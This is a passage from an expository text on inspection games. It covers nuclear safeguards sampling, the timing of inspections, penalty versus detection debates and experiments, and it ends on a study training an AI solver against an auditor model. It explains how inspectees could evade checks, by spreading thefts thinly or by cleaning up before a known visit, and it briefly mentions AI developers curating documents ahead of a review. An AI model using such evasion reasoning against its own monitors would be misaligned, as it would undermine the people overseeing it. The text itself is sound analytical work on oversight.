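The agency's inspection goal for a facility is to be able to conclude both that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period and that nobody has taken one abruptly during the calendar year. Detecting an abrupt diversion depends on when inspectors visit as well as on how many items they check.

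If M is the significant quantity and each item contains x, an inspectee that empties every item it touches needs M/x items, rounded up. This number is D in the working formula. The glossary lists 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 0.9 (high) as common values for the desired detection probability.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives the example of a store of 360 containers, each with 375 grams of plutonium in mixed oxide powder. The inspectee would have to empty 22 of them to get 8 kg. The working formula gives 4 checks at the low level, 12 at the medium level and 36 at the high level. Four checks are very few for a store that contains almost 17 significant quantities of plutonium. They would deter the inspectee only if the penalty was more than four times the gain. With 36 checks, a penalty of more than a ninth of the gain would be enough.

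The agency does not make this comparison itself. In its glossary, it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and assumes only that better detection deters more. It can set different detection probabilities for different states, as part of a plan for each one. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards* likewise treats the significant quantity and the time limits as settled and the detection probability as still open to choice.

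The number of checks depends heavily on the significant quantity, though. If the agency had chosen 4 kg of plutonium instead of 8, the inspectee would need to empty only 11 containers instead of 22, and the high level would take 68 checks instead of 36. The 36 checks would still detect a theft of 4 kg with a probability of 69%. Taking 4 kg in each of two accounting periods does not help the inspectee if the inspectors draw a new sample of the same size each time. The chance of escaping twice is 0.9¹¹ × 0.9¹¹, the same as for emptying all 22 containers at once, and it is lower if the first 11 are still empty at the second inspection.

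### Taking a little from many containers

So far the inspectee has emptied every container it took material from, which keeps the number of containers with losses low. If the inspector uses a cheap instrument that detects only large losses, the inspectee may do better to take less from each of a larger number of containers, as in the spent fuel pond described earlier.

The manual deals with this by adding a smaller sample of better measurements. In its example, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, and an inspector wants a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. Emptying 75 containers would yield that amount, so the formula gives 470 checks. These can be quick tests, such as tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right.

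Suppose the quick test cannot reliably detect a loss of less than 20%. The inspectee could then take just under 4 kg from each of about 375 containers, and all 470 quick checks might pass. But a random sample is much more likely to include one of 375 falsified containers than one of 75, so 96 accurate measurements are enough to restore the 95% chance of detection. The expensive instrument needs a smaller sample because the thefts that only it can detect must involve more containers.

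The manual sets the 20% cautiously. If the quick instrument has a standard error of 5%, the planner assumes it will miss every loss smaller than four standard errors, although it would catch some of them.

The inspectee could go further and take 125 grams from each of the 12,000 containers. Every item sampled would then be falsified, but a loss of 0.6% per container may be smaller than the measurement error. To detect it, the inspectors have to add up many small differences and decide whether the total could be due to chance, and they risk accusing an honest operator.

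### Dividing the checks between strata

A plant's list usually contains several kinds of item, and the inspectee can choose among them too. The inspector sorts the list into strata, groups of similar items, and decides how many to check in each. In *Material Accountability*, Avenhaus analyzes how to verify an inventory with one class of material and then with several. He also worked with John Jaech of Exxon Nuclear on the 1982 manual, which may explain why a handbook for inspectors includes a game-theoretic solution.

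Let stratum i have Nᵢ items, each able to hide an amount μᵢ, and let the inspector check nᵢ of them. The inspectee wants to hide a total of M and may divide it among the strata as it likes. If it falsifies Dᵢ items in stratum i, the inspector misses all of them with probability about (1 − nᵢ/Nᵢ)^Dᵢ.

Hiding one kilogram in stratum i takes 1/μᵢ items, so each kilogram hidden there multiplies the inspectee's chance of escape by

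(1 − nᵢ/Nᵢ)^(1/μᵢ).

If this factor is higher in one stratum than in the others, the inspectee will hide everything there. The inspector should then move checks into that stratum from the safer ones, and can go on improving the result in this way until the factor is the same everywhere. Taking logarithms, this means that

−ln(1 − nᵢ/Nᵢ) = kμᵢ

for some constant k. When the inspector checks only a small fraction of each stratum, the left side is close to nᵢ/Nᵢ, which gives

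nᵢ ≈ kμᵢNᵢ.

The product μᵢNᵢ is the total amount of material that the inspectee can hide in stratum i. The inspector should therefore divide the checks among the strata in proportion to these amounts, which makes the inspectee indifferent about where to hide what it takes.

Hiding M kilograms succeeds with probability e^(−kM). Setting this equal to β determines k, and substituting k gives nᵢ = Nᵢ(1 − β^(μᵢ/M)). This is the working formula applied to each stratum separately, as if the whole theft had taken place there, so an inspector could have reached the same answer without game theory.

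Consider a store with 1,000 large containers, each holding 0.4 kg of plutonium, and 2,000 small ones, each holding 0.1 kg. The large containers hold a total of 400 kg and the small ones 200 kg. To get 8 kg, the inspectee must empty 20 large containers, 80 small ones or some mixture. For a detection probability of 90%, the formula gives 109 checks on the large containers and 57 on the small ones, close to the two-to-one ratio of the material. The detection probability is about 90% whether the inspectee empties 20 large containers, 80 small ones, or 10 large and 40 small.

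Suppose the inspector instead divided the same 166 checks in proportion to the *number* of containers, with 55 for the large ones and 111 for the small. The detection probability would be 99% if the inspectee targeted the small containers but only 68% if it targeted the large ones, so it would target the large ones.

The inspectee's equilibrium strategy is to falsify the same share of items in every stratum. In this store it could empty 13 large containers and 28 small ones, which together contain exactly 8 kg. That would falsify about 1.3% or 1.4% of each stratum, so a check would be about equally likely to find a falsified item in any of them, and the inspector would gain almost nothing by moving checks between strata. This plan is useful to inspectors because it shows that no other division of the 166 checks could do noticeably better, although the manual mentions the inspectee's best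 plan only to say that inspectors have no interest in it.

In the manual's seven-stratum example, one stratum has 12,000 items of 20 kg and another has 47,760 items of 5 kg. They contain almost the same amount of uranium, so they get almost the same number of checks, 470 and 475, even though the second has four times as many items. The other five strata get 49 checks between them. The example also covers three ways of spreading a theft of 1,500 kg over the strata. In some strata the inspectors would miss the loss more than 80% of the time, but the chance of missing it in all of them is between 4.3% and 4.9%, just under the 5% they were aiming for. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) uses a better approximation to reduce the number of accurate measurements. Detection still depends on the total amount falsified and not on how the inspectee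 distributes it.

According to the manual, the time and money a check takes do not affect the result either. If the inspector made fewer checks in a stratum because measurements there were slow or expensive, and that stratum was large enough to hide the whole theft, the inspectee would put all of it there, and the checks elsewhere would be wasted.

### What the inspector has to rely on

Inspectors who sample from a list can't find anything that is not on it. This became a serious problem for the IAEA after it discovered undeclared material and activities in some states whose agreements covered all their nuclear material. From 1993 the agency worked on ways to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model protocol that gives it more information and access. An operator can also make a false list look true by borrowing material from another plant for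 an inspection. The agency would then count the material twice, so it sometimes inspects both plants at the same time.

The formula also treats all items in a stratum as equal. Jaech and Donoho (1989) say in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is generally untrue to some extent. Suppose the 1,000 large containers in the example above average 0.4 kg, but half of them contain 0.7 kg and half 0.1 kg. The inspectee can then get its 8 kg from 12 of the fuller containers instead of 20 average ones, and the detection probability drops from 90% to 75%. If the inspector sorts the two kinds into separate strata, 92 checks on the fuller containers and 15 on the others bring it back to 90%, which is two fewer checks in total than before.

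It is harder to guarantee that the inspector will recognize a falsified item when checking it. The method in *Attributes Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) assumes that false items are plainly different from true ones, so the inspector never accuses an honest operator. If a check recognizes a falsified item only half the time, the 45 checks on the list of 1,000 items give a detection probability of 68% instead of 90%, and the inspector needs about 90 checks to get back to 90%. The glossary therefore states that a sample planned for 90% may achieve less. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* estimates the detection probabilities achieved for thefts of up to two significant quantities, using realistic measurement errors and typical inspection data.

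Even a successful check may not lead to a penalty. For planning purposes, the manual counts a single falsified item in the sample as detection. Under the manual, inspectors next work out how much the discrepancy affects the plant's accounts, and they could also let the operator correct its records and then inspect again. The detection probability in the formula is therefore the chance of finding a discrepancy. If an inspectee can pass off half of such discoveries as bookkeeping mistakes, a nominal 90% detection probability deters only as much as a 45% chance of being penalized.

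Finally, the inspectee must not learn which items the inspector will check while it still has time to restore the falsified ones. If 50 of 1,000 items are falsified, a random sample of 45 includes only 2.25 of them on average. An operator that sees the selection the evening before and can refill two or three containers overnight therefore has a good chance of hiding a theft that, by the formula, the inspector should detect nine times out of ten. Checking every twentieth item on the list is also risky, because anyone who sees the first two selections can work out the rest. The manual assigns the drawing of the sample to inspectors on site and explains how to do it with a table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer.

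## When to inspect: random and fixed dates, from 1982 on

Inspectors hide their choice of containers from the inspectee until the last moment, but they should not always hide the date of their visit.

Suppose that a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to find any violation begun during the year. Nuclear plants have such an inspection, the physical inventory verification. A violation that begins on 1 January still runs for a year before anyone finds it. To find it sooner, the inspector can make one or more smaller visits during the year, called interim inspections, and must decide when to make them.

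The inspectee wants the longest possible delay between the start of the violation and its discovery, and the inspector wants the shortest. Avenhaus and Krieger call this "playing for time" and contrast it with "critical time", where only discovery before a deadline counts, as in Dresher's game. We assume for now that a visit finds any violation already under way and that the inspectee cannot undo a violation.

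### One visit that the inspectee cannot see

An inspectee can't notice some inspections, such as a check of data from remote sensors. If the inspector makes this check on the same date every year, the middle of the year is best. An inspectee that knows the date will start a violation either on 1 January or just after the check, and either way has half a year until the check or the end of the year. Choosing the date at random, with every day equally likely, is no better, because an inspectee that starts on 1 January still has half a year on average before the check.

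Diamond (1982), in *Minimax policies for unobservable inspections*, found inspection policies with better odds and applied them to a machine that may fail unnoticed between regular replacements, at a cost that grows until someone discovers the failure. This is again the cautious engineer's problem. Avenhaus and Krieger replaced the machine with an inspectee.

Take the year as the unit of time, and let q(t) be the probability density of the visit at time t. Consider an inspectee that plans to start at time s and could instead start a moment later, at s + ds. Starting later usually leaves the date of discovery unchanged, so the violation runs for ds less. But with probability q(s)ds the visit falls within that moment. The violation then escapes the visit and runs until the end of the year, which gains the inspectee 1 − s. The loss and the gain are equal when

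q(s)(1 − s) = 1, so that q(s) = 1/(1 − s).

With this density the inspectee is indifferent between starting dates up to T, the time at which the total probability reaches 1. Solving −ln(1 − T) = 1 gives T = 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. (Here e is the base of natural logarithms, 2.718, not the cost of an inspection.) If the inspectee starts at T, no visit remains before the year-end inspection, which finds the violation after 1/e of a year. The expected delay for any start up to T is therefore 134 days, compared with 183 for a fixed visit in the middle of the year.

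The inspector cannot do better than this. If the inspectee starts on 1 January with probability 1/e, and has started by any later time s up to T with probability 1/(e(1 − s)), the expected delay is at least 134 days whatever date the inspector chooses.

T falls on about 19 August, and the inspector never visits after that. A violation that begins after T lasts less than 134 days even without a visit, because the year-end inspection will find it. Allowing later visits would shorten only these brief violations, and would make a visit less likely earlier in the year, when a violation could last longest.

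To choose the date, the inspector picks a number u between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and comes at time 1 − e^(−u). If u is 0.5, the visit is on 24 May. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that a plant may not grant access at the time the formula gives, such as 2:17 a.m. on a Sunday. Limiting the possible dates, as they do in another version, adds little delay. If visits and violations can take place only on the first of a month, the inspector should come on 1 February with probability 1/11, on 1 March with probability 1/10, and so on up to 1/5 on 1 August, with the remaining 6% on 1 September. The expected delay is then 144 days, ten more than with a free choice of date.

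The next table gives the expected delay for larger numbers of visits.

| Interim visits a year | Evenly spaced fixed dates | Hidden random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 days | 134 days |
| 2 | 122 days | 78 days |
| 3 | 91 days | 55 days |
| 12 | 28 days | 15 days |

With k fixed visits the delay is 1/(k + 1) of a year. With hidden random visits it quickly approaches 1/(2k + 2/3) as k grows, so secrecy eventually shortens the delay almost as much as doubling the number of visits would.

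In Diamond's solution, a single random number determines all the dates. With two visits, the first is in the first 153 days and the second is between day 153 and day 287. If the first is on day 79, for example, the second is always on day 236. An inspectee that noticed the first visit could therefore work out the date of the second.

### One visit that the inspectee can see

Inspectors who come to the site are hard to miss. The inspectee can wait for them, and start once they have left.

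This is enough to cancel the advantage of a random date. Suppose the inspectee tosses a coin on 1 January. If it lands heads, the inspectee starts at once, and if tails, it starts right after the visit. If the visit takes place at time t, the delay is t in the first case and 1 − t in the second. The average is

½t + ½(1 − t) = ½,

whatever t is and however the inspector chose it. No schedule can bring the expected delay below half a year. A fixed visit in the middle of the year keeps it to exactly half a year, so it is as good as any random one, and the inspector can announce it in advance. With k visits, the inspector's best plan is to space them evenly.

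In the model, a random inspection date has no advantage over a fixed one, although practitioners sometimes tell Avenhaus and Krieger that it must have some, since it leaves the other side unsure. The inspector may draw the date at random as long as the average is the middle of the year, but this does not shorten the delay.

A random date can be worse than a fixed one. Avenhaus and Krieger let the inspectee start only at the beginning of the year or right after a visit. An inspectee that could start at any time would exploit a badly chosen distribution of dates. Suppose the inspector comes either in the first days of January or in the last days of December, with equal probability. The average date is still the middle of the year, but the inspectee can wait out the first few days and then has almost a full year, whether or not the inspector has come. A date drawn uniformly from the whole year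 avoids this and keeps the expected delay at half a year.

These delays also determine which inspectees comply. Suppose a violation yields a steady gain of g per year, which the inspectee keeps, and discovery brings a penalty b. A violation with an expected delay of D years is then worth gD − b, so the inspectee complies if b is greater than gD. Without interim visits, the penalty must exceed g to deter a violation. One visible visit lowers this threshold to 0.5g, and one hidden visit timed by Diamond's odds lowers it to 0.37g.

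A hidden visit needs a random date only when the penalty is between 0.37g and 0.5g. With a penalty of 0.6g, for instance, an inspectee that knows the date still complies if the visit falls between day 146 and day 219, because neither the time before the visit nor the time after it is long enough to make a violation worthwhile. Avenhaus calls this range of dates the "cone of deterrence", a name he takes from Kilgour's work on arms control. If the penalty is below 0.37g, no schedule for a single visit can deter a violation.

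### Who can react to whom

Avenhaus and Krieger sort inspection games into four cases, according to whether each side fixes its plan at the start of the year or decides step by step.

| | Inspector fixes all dates at the start | Inspector sets the next date after each visit |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspectee fixes its starting date in advance** | Diamond's random dates | The same for one visit; no solution known for more |
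| **Inspectee decides again after each visit** | Evenly spaced dates | Evenly spaced dates |

In the cases with a solution, the inspector gains nothing by setting its dates one at a time. The outcome depends on whether the inspectee can react to the inspections. An inspectee that sees every visit still belongs in the top row if its preparations take so long that it must set the starting date months ahead. Avenhaus points out that an inspectee that has committed in advance is formally in the same position as one that cannot see the inspector.

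The table assumes that visits never miss a violation. Suppose instead that each misses with probability β, the non-detection probability, while the year-end inspection remains certain. With one visible visit at time t, an inspectee that starts at once has an expected delay of (1 − β)t + β, and one that waits has 1 − t. These are equal when

t = (1 − β)/(2 − β),

and the delay is then 1/(2 − β). If the visit misses half the time, it should take place after four months instead of six, and the expected delay rises from 183 days to 243. An unreliable visit comes earlier because a violation that is already under way may survive it and run to the end of the year.

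With a hidden visit, the expected delay becomes e^(−(1 − β)), or 221 days when β is 0.5. Hiding the visit then saves 22 days, compared with 48 when the check is perfect, so a better instrument makes secrecy more valuable.

For k visible visits, the delay is 1/(1 + k(1 − β)). Two visits that each miss half the time, at the end of March and the end of June, are thus as good as one perfect visit in the middle of the year, but only if the second visit has a fresh chance of finding what the first one missed. If the instrument cannot detect the inspectee's method, the second visit adds nothing.

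### Two models from economics

Economists have studied the same choice between random and fixed dates for regulators and employers. They also assume that the inspector can commit to a schedule, but they ask which schedule costs least while keeping the other side working.

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) consider a firm whose quality is high or low and changes at random moments. Effort makes high quality more likely. The public learns the quality only when the regulator inspects and publishes the result. The firm profits from a good reputation, and there are no fines.

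Effort today helps the firm only if the improvement lasts until the next inspection. Let r be the interest rate, λ the rate at which quality changes, and T the date of the next inspection. The firm makes full effort at time t if the expected value of e^(−(r + λ)(T − t)) is at least (r + λ)/λ times the cost of effort. With r = 0.1, λ = 1 and an effort cost of 0.2, the expected value must be at least 0.22.

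With fixed dates, this condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. On these figures, meeting it then requires an inspection every 1.4 years, which gives the firm far more incentive than it needs as the next date approaches. If inspections instead come at a constant random rate, with the same chance every day however long ago the last one was, the firm always has just enough incentive. This requires an inspection only every 3.2 years on average, less than half as many. The constant rate is the continuous version of the fixed monthly probability that prevents a test-ban quota from running out.

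The best schedule depends on what the regulator wants from inspections:

- If it wants only to motivate the firm, and has no other use for the information, it should inspect at random at a constant rate.
- If the firm needs no motivation and the regulator wants only to learn its quality, fixed dates are best. Just after an inspection the regulator knows the quality, so another visit would teach it little.
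- If both matter, fixed dates are best when inspections are cheap enough, because a regulator that inspects often for the sake of information motivates the firm anyway. When inspections or effort are expensive, the best schedule has a quiet period after each inspection, then a visit with some probability on a set date, then random visits at a constant rate.

A regulator with many firms can run the combined schedule by keeping two lists. Recently inspected firms go on the first list and receive no visits for a set time. The regulator then inspects some of them and moves the rest to the second list, where it inspects firms at random. If quality changes very quickly and inspections are correspondingly cheap, the period without visits disappears and all inspections are random. Varas and colleagues expect moderate fines to favour fixed dates, since a firm that fears a fine needs less motivation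 from the schedule, but they do not solve that case.

Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, reach a different conclusion about when inspection dates should be random and when they should be fixed. A worker has a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Working makes a breakthrough more likely and a breakdown less likely. The employer fires the worker if an inspection shows any past shirking.

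If inspections always reveal shirking, the best schedule depends on whether work does more to speed up breakthroughs or to prevent breakdowns. In a research project, where it mainly speeds up breakthroughs, the employer should inspect at regular intervals. For a guard at a nuclear plant, whose work mainly prevents breakdowns, the employer should inspect at random at a constant rate. A researcher who shirks makes the project last longer, and so can expect to still be there when the inspection comes. A guard who shirks may cause a breakdown before then, so a distant inspection is a weak deterrent and there has to be some chance of an early one.

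Choosing the wrong type of schedule can be expensive. In one numerical example of a research project, random inspections cost 83% more than regular ones. In the matching example for a guard, regular inspections cost about a third more than random ones.

If shirking does not always leave evidence, a second inspection soon after the first is largely wasted, which favours spacing them out. Regular dates then remain best even for some work that mainly prevents breakdowns. The employer should combine a period without inspections, a possible visit at its end, and random visits after that only when the preventive effect is large enough.

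Ball and Knoepfle argue that random inspections have an advantage in earlier models, including that of Varas and colleagues, because those models assume that a lazy firm can recover before the inspector arrives, so the inspection does not reveal its laziness. In Ball and Knoepfle's model, past shirking remains detectable. Regular and random inspections then cost the same if inspections are perfect and the worker's conduct does not affect how long the project lasts. This agrees with Avenhaus and Krieger, in whose model violations also stay visible until the next visit. But if the evidence fades quickly once the worker starts working again, random inspections become best in Ball and Knoepfle's model too.

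### Hiding in time, and finding out too late

The case for fixed dates therefore depends on the inspectee being unable to clean up before the visit. Suppose a factory can stop an illegal process and remove all traces in two weeks. If it knows the date of every inspection, it can run the process for most of the year and never be caught, so no penalty would deter it, however large. If the factory runs the process on 300 days of the year, one surprise visit on a random day has an 82% chance of catching it. Two weeks' notice would reduce that chance to zero.

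Ongoing effort is easier to fake than a stock of plutonium, because an inspectee who is missing plutonium has to get it back or make a convincing substitute. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, find that American nursing homes slacken after an inspection and improve as the next one approaches. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* raises a similar worry that AI developers could use advance notice of a review to curate documents.

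 Unannounced spot checks are among the alternatives considered in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

A fixed inspection date can be better than a random one when violations must be found by a deadline. Drawing the date with Diamond's odds gives a shorter delay on average, but a violation that starts on 1 January can go undiscovered for up to 231 days. Suppose the inspectee needs six months to finish a weapon, and discovery after that is useless. A fixed mid-year visit, together with the year-end inspection, finds every violation in time. With Diamond's odds, a violation begun on 1 January has a 31% chance of reaching the six-month mark undiscovered.

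If the inspectee needs only one month for a violation, the fixed visit is almost useless, because a violation begun on 1 January is complete long before the inspector comes. A visit in a secretly chosen month has about a one in twelve chance of coming in time. If the inspectee can see the visits, the inspector is playing Dresher's game again and has to save some visits for later.

When violations stay visible, fixed dates are best if the inspector can make enough visits to leave no gap longer than the deadline. The year-end inspection is enough for low-enriched uranium, which has a conversion time of a year. For metallic plutonium, which has a conversion time of seven days, the inspector would need 52 interim visits a year, and an inspector with fewer has to make the dates unpredictable.

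## Heavier penalties or more inspections: a dispute from 1968 to the present

An inspector that cannot make more visits can ask for a heavier penalty instead. The deterrence threshold g/(g + b) falls as the penalty b rises, so even rare inspections seem sufficient if the penalty is large enough. The economist Gary Becker made this argument in 1968. In 1989 the political scientist George Tsebelis used the inspection game to argue that heavier penalties do not reduce violations.

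To make the dispute easier to follow, we measure the sanction by f, the total a violator loses by getting caught rather than getting away. A caught violator forgoes the gain g and also suffers the penalty b, so f = g + b and the threshold is g/f.

### Becker's case for rare, heavy fines

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. Becker then asks which combination of detection and punishment costs society least. The total loss is

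L = D(O) + C(P, O) + sPfO,

where O is the number of offences, D the net harm they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and s the social cost of each unit of punishment. For a fine, s is about zero, because the public receives what the offender pays. For prison it is more than 1, because society also pays for guards and buildings.

If offenders care only about the average loss, Pf, the government can halve the detection probability P and double f without changing the average loss, the number of offences or the harm they do. But C falls, because the police have less to do. Since this step can be repeated, Becker concludes that P should go "arbitrarily close to zero" while f rises to match. If 1,000 firms could each gain 100 by a violation, the inspector must check 500 of them at f = 200 to bring the average loss up to 100, but only 50 at f = 2,000 and 5 at f = 20,000.

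Becker did not recommend rare, heavy fines for every offence. People who dislike risk fear them more than frequent, light fines with the same average, which strengthens the argument for them. People who like risk fear them less, and for these people the best policy usually has a moderate P. Becker cites studies of seven American felonies in which offending usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence, and infers that these offenders liked risk.

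### Tsebelis's reply

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) objects that this kind of calculation treats the chance of meeting a police patrol as given, like the chance of rain for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But police officers also make decisions, and they have less reason to patrol if few drivers speed. Tsebelis calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

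Let an inspection cost the inspector k, and let a catch be worth r to it, with r greater than k. As in the simple game for a single occasion, each side's probability leaves the other indifferent. Setting g − pf = 0 for the inspectee and qr − k = 0 for the inspector gives the inspection rate p and the violation rate q:

p = g/f and q = k/r.

These are the earlier rates in other letters, and the sanction f appears only in the first.

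If g = 4, f = 10, k = 1 and r = 4, the inspector inspects 40% of the time and 25% of inspectees violate. In 1,000 encounters there are 400 inspections and 250 violations, of which the inspector catches 100. If f doubles to 20, the inspection rate falls to 20% and the violation rate stays at 25%, so there are 200 inspections and still 250 violations, of which the inspector catches 50. The heavier sanction halves the number of inspections, but undetected violations rise from 150 to 200.

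At first, the inspectees would respond to the change by complying, because with inspection still at 40%, a violation would bring an average penalty of 8 for a gain of 4. The inspectors would then find no violations and would inspect less. Once the inspection rate fell below 20%, the gain from a violation would again exceed the average penalty.

To reduce violations in this game, the government has to change the inspector's payoffs. If catching a violator is worth 8 to the inspector instead of 4, the violation rate falls to 12.5% and the inspection rate doesn't change. Tsebelis (1990) extended the result on penalties to any game that meets four general conditions. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, found the same result in a model where each side lacks information about the other and in a model with more than two strategies.

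### Whether the inspector can react

Spengler explains that Becker's result holds when the probability of detection is fixed from outside, and Tsebelis's result holds when that probability depends on what the inspector stands to gain. The next table uses the same numbers as before.

| The inspector | f = 10 | f = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| reacts freely | inspects 40%; 25% violate | inspects 20%; 25% violate |
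| reacts freely and keeps the fine | inspects 40%; 10% violate | inspects 20%; 5% violate |
| is committed to a rate of 30% | everyone violates | nobody violates |
| is committed to a rate just above the threshold | inspects 40%; nobody violates | inspects 20%; nobody violates |

If an inspector is committed to a 30% inspection rate, the heavier sanction produces full compliance, because it lowers the value of a violation to the inspectee from 4 − 3 = 1 to 4 − 6 = −2. If the inspector already had full compliance, the heavier sanction lets it halve its inspection rate. Both results agree with Becker.

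The second row comes from the equilibrium in Kolokoltsov and colleagues, where the inspector collects the fine and would otherwise lose what the violator gains. Catching a violator is then worth f to the inspector, and the violation rate is k/f if inspections detect every violation. A heavier fine reduces violations even without commitment, because it gives the inspector more reason to look for them. Tsebelis's result also requires, then, that the inspector gain nothing extra from a heavier sanction. That assumption is reasonable for prison sentences but not for fines collected by a tax office. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* applies Tsebelis's game to tax evasion and calls his result misleading.

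Real inspectorates fall between the rows. A police force that plans each month's patrols from the previous month's offences is close to Tsebelis's inspector, and an inspectorate whose treaty fixes how often it inspects is close to Becker's. A parliament that cuts the inspectorate's budget after several quiet years also reacts to offences, but more slowly.

In *Crime and Punishment*, an exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), William Bianco argued that the game should be repeated. An inspector that expects to meet the same inspectees again has a reason to keep inspecting when violations are rare, because doing so protects its reputation. Repetition can thus partly replace a formal commitment.

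*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* finds that heavier punishment can reduce deterrence when an authority delegates monitoring to an agent. In its model, the authority sees only how many offenders the agent catches. Suppose 100 people violate when the agent checks 20% of them, and 25 when it checks 80%. The agent reports 20 catches either way, so an agent that dislikes the work will check 20%, and the authority cannot use pay to make it check more. Heavier punishment lowers the highest rate of monitoring that the authority can obtain, so more people may violate. If the agent is strongly motivated to fight crime for its own sake, the problem is reversed, and the authority can obtain only high rates.

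### Laboratory tests

Researchers cannot easily separate these explanations using field data on crime, because penalties, policing and offending all change together. In a laboratory, they can raise the penalty and hold everything else constant.

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, designed an experiment to test both of Tsebelis's predictions, that a higher punishment reduces inspection and that it has no effect on crime. In the game, an offender gains a fixed amount and loses a larger amount if caught, while an inspector pays for each inspection and earns a reward for each catch. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, studied the inspectors' incentives, which in theory affect only the offenders' behavior.

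The experiments supported the first prediction more than the second. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and reports that higher punishment does reduce inspection, but that offenders also respond to it more than the equilibrium predicts. In the example above, doubling the sanction would lower the inspection rate below 40%, as Tsebelis says, but it would also lower the violation rate below 25%.

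Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, report two laboratory experiments and explain the deterrence by how few steps ahead people think. An offender who thinks one step ahead sees the heavier punishment and violates less. An inspector who thinks two steps ahead expects this and inspects less. To return to the equilibrium, the offender would have to think a third step ahead, realize that inspections have become rarer, and start violating again. If most people stop before that, violations and inspections both fall, as they did in the laboratory. But offenders might also learn from experience that inspections have become rarer. A police force and its public have years to learn, far longer than the afternoon an experiment takes.

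Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for violators with bonuses for those who comply. In each round a worker chose high or low effort while an employer decided whether to inspect. Here standard theory predicts that fines deter low effort and that bonuses encourage it. The reason is easy to see if the employer collects the fine and pays the bonus. With the earlier numbers (g = 4, f = 10, k = 1, r = 4), an extra fine of 1 raises the value of a catch from 4 to 5 and lowers the violation rate from 25% to 20%. A bonus of 1 for each worker found complying makes inspection more expensive. The employer is then indifferent when

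q = (1 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 40%,

so more workers shirk than without the bonus.

In the experiment, fines deterred low effort. *Bankers, beware*, a university briefing on the experiment by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports that bonuses did not make workers try harder, and that employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. The benefit went to the employers, since workers earned less than they did without fines. The experiment doesn't contradict Tsebelis, because theory already predicts that fines deter in this game. It supports the second row of the table, where the party that pays for inspections also collects the fines.

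### Populations that learn by imitation

The equilibrium assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and chooses exactly the right odds. In population models, people instead copy whoever seems to be doing better. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model one inspector facing a large population of such people, then add social norms and an inspector who considers how today's enforcement will affect future crime.

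In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), both citizens and inspectors imitate colleagues who do better. At each step, a citizen and an inspector play one round, and each then compares payoffs with a randomly chosen colleague who played in another round. If the colleague did better, the player switches to the colleague's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

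In very large populations, this produces endless cycles in which violations rise, inspections increase, violations fall, and inspections decrease. Averaged over a cycle, the violation rate is k/r and the inspection rate is g/f, as in Tsebelis's equilibrium. A heavier sanction does not change the average violation rate, but it can make the swings wider, so that almost everyone violates at the peak.

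In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies on each side. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, starting with half the citizens violating and half the inspectors inspecting, and ran each setting 100,000 times. With the gain held fixed, violation nearly always died out when the sanction was very heavy, and it also died out when the sanction was only slightly larger than the gain. For sanctions in between, every citizen was likely to end up violating.

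The result for heavy sanctions depends on a technical choice. The model divides every payoff difference by the largest one in the game, so that no switching probability exceeds 1. With g = 4, k = 1 and r = 4, an inspector who sees a colleague make a catch has a 50% chance of starting to inspect if the sanction is 10, but only a 3% chance if it is 104. A caught violator who meets a successful complier still switches for certain. The inspectors therefore change so slowly that the violators disappear before the inspectors cut back on inspections. In effect, the heavy sanction comes close to committing the inspectors to inspect. But it is hard to see why a heavier fine for citizens should make inspectors slower to learn from each other.

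Light sanctions work instead by keeping violators common enough that inspection stays profitable until every inspector inspects. Violation then dies out, but the inspectors go on inspecting at every opportunity forever, which few inspectorates could afford.

When inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the outcome depends on whether the violation rate starts above or below k/r, not on g or f. Suppose k/r is 25%. If 10% of citizens violate at first, inspectors do better by not inspecting, so they all stop, and eventually everyone violates. If 50% violate at first, the inspectors all start inspecting and violation dies out.

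All these final states are permanent only because nobody in the model ever tries something that nobody else is doing. Once violation has disappeared, it cannot return, even without inspections, because there is no one to copy it from. A real citizen could notice the lack of inspectors and think of violating without copying anyone, and a state bound by a treaty does not have many similar states to imitate. The model restores deterrence only for populations that learn solely by copying, which may be roughly true of fare dodging but not of planned evasion.

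### Training an AI solver under an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues apply the game to two language models in training. The solver, which plays the inspectee, answers programming problems or declines to answer. The auditor, which plays the inspector, either writes a test intended to expose a bug in the solver's code or declines. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, so "gain" and "penalty" here mean changes in reward, and the models need not understand them as gains or penalties.

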